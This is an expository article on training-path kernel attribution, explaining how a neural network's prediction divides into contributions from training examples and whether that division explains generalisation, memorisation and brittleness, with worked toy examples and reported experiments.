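# Training-path kernel attributions and what they show about generalisation and memorisation

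## Training, kernels and the puzzle of generalisation

Training-path kernel attribution divides a neural network's prediction among the examples the network was trained on. A network starts with random internal numbers, which training changes in many small steps. Each step uses some of the training examples, and each of those accounts for part of the change. An example's contribution to a prediction is the total effect of its parts of these changes on that prediction. Researchers use contributions to trace an output back to particular data and to ask whether it depends on a single memorised example or on something that many examples have in common. The method combines gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, with ideas from kernel machines, an older family of predictors that compare each new case with stored ones.

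### Gradient descent and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function f(x) whose output depends on the input x and on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, for which the usual symbol is w. A loss function L turns the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct answers (the labels) into one number, which is small when the outputs are good. The gradient of the loss lists its slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance against its slope,

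$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \, \nabla_w L(w_s),$$

where s counts the steps and ε, the learning rate, sets their length. Most practical training uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and then the procedure goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent. The sequence of parameter values from the random start to the end of training is the training path.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of judging whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). A simple model for this is f(x) = w₁ × colour + w₂ × softness, with both parameters starting at zero. If we train it on one good mango with colour 0.5, softness 0.8 and label 1, its initial output is 0, so the residual, the gap between the label and the current output, is 1. With a loss of half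 the squared residual and a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the parameters to 0.05 and 0.08 and raises the output for that mango to 0.089. The step also raises the output for mangoes outside the training data, by 0.086 for one with colour 0.6 and softness 0.7, but by only 0.013 for a hard green one with colour 0.1 and softness 0.1.

The tangent kernel measures this spillover. The output f(x) has a gradient of its own, ∇f(x), which lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for x. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their output gradients (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), taken at one point on the training path:

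$$K_w(x, x') = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x').$$

After a small step on a training example xᵢ, with the same loss, the output at x changes by roughly the learning rate times the residual of xᵢ times the tangent kernel of x and xᵢ. In the mango model the output gradient is the pair (colour, softness), so the kernel between the training mango and the similar one is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86. Multiplying this by the learning rate of 0.1 and the residual of 1 gives the 0.086 above. The rule is exact for this linear model. For a real network it is an approximation that improves as the steps shrink. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these changes along the whole training path to express a prediction as a sum over training examples.

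Two inputs can be close under the tangent kernel even if they look nothing alike. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave's peaks, which can be arbitrarily far apart along the axis. The model's gradients at these peaks are similar, so training on one can change the output at another.

### Kernel machines

A kernel, in general, is a function K(x, x′) that scores how alike two inputs are. A shopper who remembers earlier mangoes uses something like one, giving a score near 1 to a pair that match in colour and softness and a score near 0 to a pair that differ a lot. A kernel machine turns such scores into a prediction:

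$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \, K(x, x_i).$$

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, b is a constant, and each example has one weight aᵢ that does not depend on x. A remembered bad mango has the same weight for every new mango the shopper picks up, and only the similarity score varies.

The weights can be found with linear algebra. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) computed the kernel for every pair of training examples, put the results in a square matrix K, and solved Kα = y for the weights α, where y is the list of labels. If K is invertible, a solution exists for any labels, sensible or not, and fits them all exactly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the resulting predictor got only 1.2% of new digits wrong with no preprocessing of the images, although a predictor that can fit any labels might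 be expected to do badly on new data.

### Fixed and changing kernels

The tangent kernel depends on the parameters, so it can change as training changes them. How much it changes depends heavily on the network. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that as the number of neurons in each hidden layer of a fully connected network goes to infinity, the tangent kernel converges to a function that depends only on the depth, the type of neuron and the spread of the initial parameters. In this limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. Each neuron's activity barely changes, but the many small changes together still change the output. With the kernel fixed, everything that training adds to the initial output has the form of a kernel machine in the strict sense, because the similarity K(x, xᵢ) is the same at every step and each example i has a single weight,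 made up of its accumulated residuals. The theorem requires a particular scaling of the parameters. Under the scaling that practitioners normally use, the initial kernel grows without limit as the network widens, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022).

In ordinary networks, the tangent kernel changes during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained image classifiers normally up to a chosen point, froze the tangent kernel there, and continued training with the frozen kernel. Their main tests used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three passes through the data and then at a slow, steady rate. A kernel frozen after three or four passes outperformed the initial one by a factor of 3, and one frozen somewhere between 15% and 45%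 of the way through training matched the performance of full normal training. So a good part of what these networks learn is the kernel itself, that is, which inputs to treat as similar. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) says that the fixed-kernel theory "intentionally suppresses feature learning". Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that the equivalence with kernel methods fails at finite width.

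### The random-label experiment

A network generalises when it does well on inputs outside its training data. Statistical learning theory traditionally explained this by limits on the flexibility of the functions a model can learn. If a family of functions is too rigid to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern, so the fitted function should also do well on new data.

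Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks have no such rigidity. They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the networks with the same architecture and training settings. Their CIFAR10 network had about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images. They ran the same test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The results here come from runs without any of the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters.

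| Data and labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, real labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, real labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, accuracy on new images is no better than guessing, as it must be. The surprising result is in the training column, where the networks fitted random labels almost as well as real ones and took only a small constant factor longer. An explanation of generalisation that mentions only the architecture, the number of parameters or the optimiser applies equally to both rows of each pair, so it cannot account for the difference between them.

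Sterkenburg and colleagues show the difficulty for the older theory more clearly with an argument about noise. Suppose the best possible predictor would still be wrong 10% of the time because the labels are noisy. A network that fits its training data perfectly then has a training error of zero and an error on new data of at least 10%. The gap is at least 10 percentage points however much data there is, so no valid guarantee can put it lower. Yet networks that fit noisy data perfectly often predict well.

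One common answer is that gradient descent inherently tends to find simple functions among the many that fit. This can be stated precisely for linear models. If a linear model can fit the data perfectly, stochastic gradient descent started from zero finds the fit whose parameters have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). But Zhang and colleagues found that a small norm is a poor guide to generalisation. When they preprocessed the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the error on new digits halved.

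Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the field has exaggerated the puzzle. A Gaussian process, a kernel-based method with no neural network in it, reproduces the CIFAR10 result: it fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. Wilson also points to guarantees that do not penalise a model for being able to fit noise. One of them holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function h in a countable collection:

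$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(\delta \, P(h)\right)}{2n}}.$$

Here R(h) is the expected loss of the function h on new data, R̂(h) its loss on the n training examples, Δ the range of the loss, and P(h) a weight assigned to h before seeing the data. If P(h) favours functions that compress into a small file, a huge network has a good guarantee whenever training produces such a function.

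Sterkenburg and colleagues object that recent appeals to simplicity lack any theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. Wilson's inequality is a theorem with a term for the individual function, so the objection seems too strong as a reply to him. It still has some force, because the guarantee is useful only when training finds a function to which P(h) happens to assign high probability, and the inequality does not explain why gradient descent on real photographs finds such a function. The Gaussian process also matters because, if kernel methods show the same behaviour, as Jacot and colleagues also point out, then rewriting a network as a kernel machine does not by itself solve the puzzle.

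### Memorisation

Informally, a network memorises an example when it fits that example in a way that doesn't help with any other. A shopper who remembers that the mango with the torn sticker was bad has memorised one case, while a shopper who remembers that mushy brown mangoes are bad has learned a rule that also works at the next stall. A network trained on random labels can do little except memorise, because one image's label carries no information about another's.

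Real training mixes generalisation and memorisation. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, while the error on new images rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing as the fraction grew. At intermediate levels, the same network had therefore learned the remaining pattern and fitted labels that contradicted it. Training and test accuracy do not show which examples the network memorised. A formal memorisation score tests for this by comparing networks trained with and without an example. Contributions offer another way to study it, using the training path of a single network.

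### Two questions about a training example

One of two meanings of the question "Which data produced this output?" is which examples changed the prediction during the actual training run. Here, an example's contribution means its effect during that run. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes these contributions to the loss on a test example. At each step, it takes the dot product of the test example's loss gradient with that of each training example in the batch, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results over the run. In tests on GPT-2, an early language model, this first-order estimate of a single step's effect was generally off by less than 10%.

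We can instead ask how a model's output would change if a training example were absent. Answering this directly means retraining without the example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as an estimate of how the output would change if an example were removed or reweighted.

Two training runs on identical data end in different networks if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order, so part of any change measured by retraining is due to chance. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that no attribution method can trace this part to the data. Methods that average over runs describe what a newly trained network would do on average. To study one specific network, Ilyas and Engstrom hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed and change only the training set.

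The two questions can have very different answers, as the mango model shows. If we put two identical copies of the good mango in the training set and train until the output for it reaches 1, the copies have the same residual and the same gradient at every step, so each contributes 0.5. If we remove one copy and train again for long enough, the output still reaches 1, because the remaining copy keeps a large residual for longer and contributes the full 1. Removing the copy therefore has no effect on the final output. A looser form of this is common in language models. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early training document about quantum computing. Removing it makes little difference if many similar documents come later, and more if it is one of the few on the subject.

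## How a prediction divides into contributions from training examples

The tangent-kernel rule for a single small step extends to a whole training run, because the final prediction is the initial output plus all the changes that training made to it. If we keep a separate running total of these changes for each training example, we divide the prediction among the examples. The first version of this sum holds for infinitely small steps. Later versions are exact for steps of ordinary size and cover the optimisers used in practice.

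### The formula for infinitely small steps

Domingos starts from gradient descent on a loss that is a sum over the training examples, L = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Rearranging the update rule gives

$$\frac{w_{s+1} - w_s}{\epsilon} = -\nabla_w L(w_s).$$

Suppose each step takes ε units of time. The left side is then the speed at which the parameters move. As ε shrinks to zero, the jumps merge into a smooth curve w(t) that obeys

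$$\frac{dw(t)}{dt} = -\nabla_w L(w(t)).$$

This equation is known as gradient flow. While the parameters move along the curve, the output for a fixed input x changes too. By the chain rule, its speed is the sum, over all parameters, of the output's sensitivity to a parameter times the speed of that parameter:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} \frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

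The training examples enter at the next line. The loss is a sum over examples, so its slope is also a sum over examples, and a second use of the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -\sum_i r_i \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j}, \qquad r_i = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x_i)}.$$

When the loss is half the squared error, rᵢ is simply the residual. Other losses put a different measure of error in its place. If the network's output is the probability p that it gives to the correct class, for instance, and the loss is −ln p, then rᵢ is 1/p. We can now substitute this into the previous equation and do the sum over parameters first:

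$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_i r_i(t) \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i).$$

The inner sum is the tangent kernel at time t. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives the formula:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i C_i(x), \qquad C_i(x) = \int_0^T r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt.$$

Cᵢ(x) is the contribution of example i to the prediction for x. It is large if the network still had a large error on xᵢ while the gradients for xᵢ and x pointed in similar directions. It can also be negative. The initial output f₀(x) is not part of any example's contribution.

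The derivation requires a differentiable output and a differentiable loss that is a sum over examples. It doesn't depend on the number of layers or how they connect. A ranking loss compares examples with one another, so it would split into contributions from pairs instead of single examples.

To give the result the form of a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each contribution by the path kernel, which is the integral of the tangent kernel over the training path:

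$$C_i(x) = a_i \int_0^T K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt.$$

Here aᵢ is an average of rᵢ(t) that gives more weight to the times when the tangent kernel of x and xᵢ was large. This average depends on x, whereas a kernel machine has one fixed weight per example, so researchers dispute whether the model should be called a kernel machine. Domingos also gives a version that moves rᵢ inside the kernel and leaves every example with the same weight. The contributions are identical in both versions, and they are well defined even when the path kernel is zero, although computing aᵢ would then require dividing by zero.

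Some common changes to training need only small changes to the formula. A penalty on the parameters adds a term that, like the initial output, is not attributed to any example. With random batches, an example contributes only while it is in the batch. A varying learning rate multiplies the quantity inside the integral, as Guo and colleagues show. The assumption of infinitely small steps is harder to remove. Domingos considered it a good approximation in practice because learning rates must be small (0.001, say) to keep training stable, but left open what happens when they are not.

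### Exact contributions for steps of ordinary size

Real training does not follow a smooth curve. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient once and then moves the parameters in a straight line, ignoring how the gradient changes on the way. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that steps of practical size depart from gradient flow by enough to cause significant errors in the earlier formulas. Their solution is to apply the same argument to the straight line that each step really takes:

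$$w_s(t) = w_s + t\,(w_{s+1} - w_s), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Along this line the parameters move at a constant velocity,

$$\frac{dw_s(t)}{dt} = w_{s+1} - w_s = \epsilon \sum_i r_{i,s}\, \nabla_w f_{w_s}(x_i).$$

The training gradients stay fixed at their values from the start of the step, because those are the values the optimiser used. The test input's gradient has to vary, because the output for x responds to the parameters at every point they pass through. The chain rule and an integral over t then give the change in the prediction over the step:

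$$f_{w_{s+1}}(x) - f_{w_s}(x) = \epsilon \sum_i r_{i,s}\, \nabla_w f_{w_s}(x_i) \cdot \bar g_s(x), \qquad \bar g_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla_w f_{w_s(t)}(x)\, dt.$$

This equation is exact for a step of any length. It differs from the rough rule for a single step only by averaging the test gradient over the line instead of taking its value at the start.

To compute the contributions to a prediction, Bell and colleagues use a procedure that comes down to this:

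1. Save the parameters at every training step.
2. For each step, load the parameters from its start and compute the residual and output gradient of every training example.
3. Compute the test input's gradient at evenly spaced points on the line to the next saved parameters, and average the results.
4. Take the dot product of this average with each training gradient, and multiply it by the residual and the learning rate. The result is that example's contribution for the step.
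5. Add up each example's contributions over all steps.

The points in the third instruction are the integration steps, and using more of them gives a better average. For a classifier with several outputs, the dot product becomes a small square table, because the gradient of each output for the test input is compared with the gradient of each output for the training example. The contributions plus the initial output should equal the network's actual output, which gives a check on the computation. This check tests only the total, so it would not detect an error that credited one example with another's contribution.

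### One step by hand

The model f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x is about the simplest whose tangent kernel changes during training. Suppose the parameters start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and the training examples are x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 2. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples, and the learning rate is 0.1. We want to explain how training changes the prediction for x = 3, which starts at 1.5.

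The initial outputs for the training examples are 0.5 and 1, so the residuals are 0.5 and 1. The output gradient is (w₂x, w₁x), which is (0.5, 1) for the first example and (1, 2) for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its residual and the learning rate gives the two examples' parameter updates, (0.025, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.2). Their sum is (0.125, 0.25), so the new parameters are w₁ = 1.125 and w₂ = 0.75. The new prediction for x = 3 is 1.125 × 0.75 × 3 = 2.53125, a rise of 1.03125.

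The test input's gradient is (1.5, 3) at the start of the step and (2.25, 3.375) at the end. It changes linearly between these points, so its average is the midpoint, (1.875, 3.1875). Each example's contribution is the dot product of its push with this average.

| | With the starting gradient | With the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of x = 1 | 0.1875 | 0.20625 |
| Contribution of x = 2 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
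| Total | 0.9375 | 1.03125 |

Using only the starting gradient underestimates the rise by 0.09375, or about 9%. This shortfall equals 3 × 0.125 × 0.25 and arises because both parameters grew and the model multiplies them. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points, beginning with the start of the line, gives a total of about 1.022 and cuts the shortfall to a tenth of that size.

Under gradient flow, the parameters would have moved smoothly for the same 0.1 units of time. The residuals would have shrunk along the way, so the prediction would have risen by only about 0.79. The formula for infinitely small steps correctly explains that rise, but this training step produced a different one.

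The total is exact, but dividing it among the examples involves a choice. Suppose one example pushes only w₁ and another pushes only w₂. The product of the two changes adds an extra amount that depends on both examples, and the straight line gives each of them half. Bell and colleagues note that a route which changes one parameter at a time is equally valid and reproduces the same outputs. If w₁ moves first, the whole extra amount goes to the example that pushed w₂. In the model above, the choice makes no difference because the two training gradients point in the same direction. Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, derive another exact account of a gradient-descent step, which includes explicit terms for interactions between training examples. The straight line is a natural convention because it treats all parameters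 alike, and the extra amount is small when steps are short.

### Mini-batches, momentum and AdamW

Few people train networks with plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact formula to the training methods that are now standard. Its proof keeps the averaged test gradient and replaces the plain gradient step with the step the optimiser actually took.

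Mini-batches are the easiest case because an example outside the batch adds no new gradient at that step. With momentum, such an example can still contribute through its earlier gradients. The optimiser keeps a running total of gradients, multiplies it by a number β (often 0.9) at every step, adds the newest gradient, and moves the parameters against the total. A gradient from ten steps ago therefore still has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original weight. Suppose the step worked out above is followed by another, with β = 0.9 and a batch that contains only x = 2. The absent example x = 1 contributes 0.223 to the prediction for x = 3 in this second step. That is slightly more than the 0.206 from the first step, because 90% of its earlier gradient carries over and the prediction has become more sensitive to both parameters.

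AdamW, the most involved of these optimisers, combines momentum with two other features. It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so that parameters with small gradients still move. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. In the notation used so far, the result of Eichin and colleagues for N steps is

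$$f_{w_N}(x) = f_{w_0}(x) - \sum_i \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \bar g_s(x) \cdot h_s(x_i) - \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \bar g_s(x) \cdot \epsilon_s \lambda w_s.$$

The last sum is the effect of weight decay, with strength λ and learning rate εₛ. The vector hₛ(xᵢ) collects everything that example i adds to step s, including what momentum carries over from earlier steps u:

$$h_s(x_i) = \sum_{u=0}^{s} \epsilon_s \frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,s-u}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}} \; c_{u,i} \; \frac{\nabla_w \ell_i(w_u)}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}} + \delta}.$$

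Here β₁ is the momentum setting, c is the example's weight in batch u (zero if it wasn't in the batch), and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss. The square root is AdamW's estimate of the typical gradient size for each parameter, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Weight decay needs its own term because it changes the prediction without using any training example. In the first step of the hand-worked model, decay with λ = 0.1 shrinks each parameter by an extra 1% of its starting value. The examples then contribute 0.205 and 0.821, weight decay contributes −0.035, and the prediction rises by 0.992. In ordinary gradient descent with momentum, the decay can enter the running total with the gradients, so it also affects later steps.

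An AdamW contribution measures only an example's direct effect and takes the scaling by the typical gradient size v̂ as given. This size depends on the squared gradients of all recent batches, and the proof does not divide it among examples. An example with an unusually large gradient increases v̂ and so shortens the steps that other examples cause, but its own contribution does not include this indirect effect. The contributions still add up to the exact total.

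The same division works for any differentiable function of the output, such as the loss on a test example or the gap between the scores of two classes, and for the activity of neurons inside the network. Only the averaged test gradient changes. The dot product is a sum over parameters, so we can also add up only the terms for one layer to see how much of a contribution passed through it, or include only some training steps to see how much arose during that stretch of training.

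### Averages over random batches

The exact formula describes one network, whose batches and saved parameters we know. Guo and colleagues study the average prediction over all the random batches that training could have drawn. They replace the jagged training path with a smooth random process Z, which follows gradient flow but also receives random kicks of the same size and direction, on average, as those from the batches. The kicks have no average effect on the prediction to first order, which leaves, for stochastic gradient descent on the mean loss over N examples,

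$$\mathbb{E}[f_{w_k}(x)] = f_{w_0}(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{k\epsilon} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N r_i(t)\, K_{Z_t}(x, x_i)\, dt\right] + O(\epsilon).$$

𝔼 is the average over random batches. The O(ε) term is the remaining error, which is at most some constant times the learning rate. The theorem does not give the constant, so we can't use it to work out how large the error is for a particular network.

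Other optimisers change how the kernel compares gradients. With momentum, the formula compares the test input's gradient at one time with earlier training gradients, whose weight decays exponentially with age. RMSprop, which rescales steps by recent gradient size but has no momentum, gives less weight to parameters with large recent gradients. Adam, which is AdamW without its separate weight decay, has both effects. Its error bound is weaker, at O(√ε), so cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. All these theorems assume smooth networks, which excludes those with the common ReLU neuron, whose output has a kink at zero. The exact formula is less affected by kinks, because the training path usually crosses them only at isolated points.

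The error of order ε has a structure of its own. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, worked out this next term. For gradient descent without random batches it is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^N \int_0^T r_i(t)\, K^{\mathrm{cur}}_t(x, x_i)\, dt, \qquad K^{\mathrm{cur}}_t(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top H_t\, \nabla_w f(x').$$

H is the Hessian of the loss, a table of second derivatives showing how the slopes change as the parameters move. This second kernel also compares the gradients of two inputs, but it gives more weight to directions where the loss curves sharply. In the hand-worked step, the real prediction rose by about 0.24 more than it would under gradient flow. The curvature term, computed from the starting parameters, accounts for about 0.20 of that difference. This term is also a sum over examples, so it adjusts their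 contributions. The remaining error is of order ε².

Random batches add one more term, which combines the curvature of the output with the variation between batch gradients. If the output curves upwards in some direction, random movements back and forth in that direction raise it on average, even though the movements cancel out. The term is roughly proportional to one over the batch size.

Guo and colleagues tested how these errors scale with the learning rate by training a small network with smooth activation functions on 20 points from a wavy curve, at learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.005. The error that remained after subtracting the first term shrank in proportion to the learning rate, and the error that remained after subtracting the curvature term shrank in proportion to its square. The second pattern also held for test inputs outside the range of the training data, although the errors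 there were larger. With random batches, 20 runs per learning rate followed the predicted pattern more loosely.

A single network can differ considerably from the average. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a classifier 20 times for each of seven batch sizes, always from the same initial parameters and for 3,000 steps. The spread of the final outputs fell steadily as the batch size grew from 4 to the full 800 examples. With small batches, the spread was especially large near the boundary between the two classes. We therefore need to know the path a particular network took during training to explain what it learned from its data.

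### How closely the contributions add up to the output

In practice, the exact formula is only as accurate as the computed average of the test gradient. Bell and colleagues first tried it on an easy problem, using a network with one hidden layer and 3,000 points from three overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions. With 100 integration steps, the contributions reproduced the network's outputs on 100 test points to within rounding error.

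Predictions on images were harder to reproduce. Bell and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the MNIST digits, using all the training data at each step, and compared its predictions with sums that used 1, 10 and 200 integration steps. A single integration step uses only the starting gradient, as earlier methods did. The match was very sensitive to the number of integration steps, and careful averaging was needed to make it accurate.

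Eichin and colleagues measured the effect on three networks: a ResNet-9 image classifier they trained to tell cats from dogs, a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, and a convolutional network (CNN) for MNIST. The agreement column gives the share of inputs for which the summed contributions gave the same answer as the network, right or wrong. KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

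| Network | Integration steps | Agreement with the network | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 10 | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-9 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 10 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Transformer | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CNN | 10 | 0.998 | 0.0 |
| CNN | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 integration steps, the sums reproduced every decision of all three networks. With 10, the transformer's sums differed from the network's decisions about a quarter of the time, likely because small errors can build up over its long training path. The transformer trained for 1,939 steps, and the CNN for only 20 (one pass through 5,120 images in batches of 256). A number of integration steps that is enough for one network may therefore be too few for another, so it makes sense to compare the sum with the network's actual output each time.

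### Memory and computing time

Storing a separate contribution for every training step, parameter, training example and output takes an enormous amount of memory, because the number of values is the product of the four counts. A modest network with a million parameters, 10,000 training examples, 1,000 training steps and 10 outputs would produce 10¹⁴ values for one test input, or about 400 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Most questions need far fewer values. For example, keeping one total per example and output takes only 100,000 numbers, which a program can update at each step. The program still needs the saved parameters from every step (4 gigabytes here) and has to recompute the training gradients.

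Eichin and colleagues describe two shortcuts. One applies when we only want the contribution of a group of examples, such as all the pictures of cats. We can then add up their training gradients before taking the dot product. This loses no accuracy, but we can't separate the contributions of individual examples afterwards.

The other shortcut, skipping some of the training steps, does lose accuracy. The researchers trained the MNIST network for five passes through the data and ranked its steps by how much each changed the loss on a separate batch of images. Keeping the top 60% of steps still gave sums that mostly agreed with the network's decisions. Skipping steps also causes a problem with momentum. A saved copy of the optimiser contains the running total of past gradients but not which examples they came from, so each example's share can only be estimated. Together, the two shortcuts made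 it possible to apply the method to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, using 37 saved points from its training.

For the small MNIST network, computing contributions took 170 seconds. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from different points in training without averaging along each step, took 100 seconds, and TRAK, another common attribution method, took 114. Eichin and colleagues say the computation required is often comparable to a single training run. In their own work, however, all the training and retraining took less than 5 hours on part of an A100 graphics processor, while one full analysis of the networks took about 20 hours on a more powerful H200.

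## Whether the division explains generalisation

The fact that contributions add up to a network's output supports much less than the three conclusions Domingos drew from it. He concluded that a trained network stores its training examples and matches each new input against them, and that this explains why networks are brittle, with performance that can fall quickly as inputs move away from the training data. He also concluded that deep learning may not discover new representations of data at all, contrary to the usual view of why it works. In *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, the slides of a talk, he calls deep networks "just kernel machines with a particular kernel".

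### Storing and matching examples

According to Domingos, a network's parameters are a superposition of its training examples, in which each example appears as its gradient. In one sense this is simply true. Under gradient flow, the final parameters are

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_i \int_0^T r_i(t)\, \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x_i)\, dt.$$

But we can't generally recover the terms of a sum from its total. The mango model still has only two parameters when trained on a million mangoes. We can write its prediction for a new mango as a sum of a million contributions, but two parameters can't store a million examples. The model has learned a rule about colour and softness.

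The hand-worked model f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x also illustrates this point. Suppose we start again at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5 and train by gradient flow until the loss is zero, once on x = 1 alone (label 1), once on x = 2 alone (label 2), and once on both. All three runs end at the same parameters, because gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² at its initial value of 0.75 and a perfect fit needs w₁ × w₂ = 1. In each run the prediction for x = 3 rises from 1.5 to 3. In the first run x = 1 contributes the whole rise, in the second x = 2 does, and in the third they contribute 0.3 and 1.2. The three trained networks are identical and so generalise identically, and the contributions differ only because the training histories differ. Contributions therefore describe how training produced the network, not a search through stored examples that the network carries out when it receives an input.

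Domingos also thinks the kernel form helps explain why networks often seem to memorise and replay whole training examples, even when they generalise well. Replay would require one or a few contributions to outweigh the rest, which depends on the values of the kernel and the residuals. The mango model has the same kind of sum without any replay.

### Brittleness

Many kernel machines predict poorly far from their training data. The common Gaussian kernel, for instance, is exp(−d²/2) for two inputs at distance d (in suitable units). It is about 0.61 at distance 1 and less than 0.000004 at distance 5. Far from all the training examples, every term in the sum is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the constant b.

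The tangent kernel need not fade with distance. In the model f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x, the kernel of x and xᵢ is (w₁² + w₂²) × x × xᵢ, which grows as x moves away. After training on 1 and 2, the model is also right at 300. Domingos's sine-wave example, in which distant peaks have similar gradients, also counts against the brittleness argument. On a toy problem with three clusters of points, Bell and colleagues found that, in most directions, kernel values were higher and the estimated uncertainty was lower the farther an input was from the training data. Such a network may well be wrong far from its data, but fading contributions would not be the reason.

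Image classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. Distance from the data explains these failures poorly, because the altered image is still very close to the original. A kernel-based explanation would have to show that the tangent kernel changes sharply between the two images, and the formula doesn't imply this.

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) conclude more cautiously from the theorem that networks should do well near their training data, but that there is no particular reason to expect them to do well farther away. This conclusion is easier to defend because it allows for models that do extrapolate.

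### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

The weights in a kernel machine are fixed, but in the formula Domingos derived they depend on the new input, as he says in a remark after the theorem.

The weight a training example needs in the path-kernel sum can depend heavily on the new input. Suppose an example has a residual of 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. Its tangent kernel with one new input is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and with another new input it is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The path kernel is the same for both inputs, but the example contributes ten times as much to the first prediction as to the second, so no single weight can reproduce both contributions.

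Domingos replies in the slides that the coefficients depend on the new input "but only through kernels". That's correct, but these are the tangent kernels at every moment of training, so the path kernel alone isn't enough to work out a prediction. Letting the weights vary with x also means that the general form places almost no restriction on the function. For any function f, we could set a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever the kernel isn't zero, give every other example a weight of zero, and call the result a kernel machine. The theorem is still informative because it gives particular weights.

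Courtois and colleagues find the varying weights "difficult to interpret" and point out that a weaker claim is exactly true, namely that the rate at which the output changes is a kernel machine. At any moment, each training example has one residual, whatever the new input. Training therefore produces a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel and weights, and the network's output is its initial output plus their sum. Bell and colleagues call this an ensemble of kernel machines.

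Moving the residuals inside the kernel gives every example the same weight, but the result isn't a kernel in the strict sense. A strict kernel must be symmetric, so that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x), and positive semi-definite, so that the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the numbers c. These conditions guarantee that K is the dot product of two lists of features. A residual inside the kernel breaks the symmetry because it belongs to only one of the inputs. Bell and colleagues reject an earlier construction for this reason.

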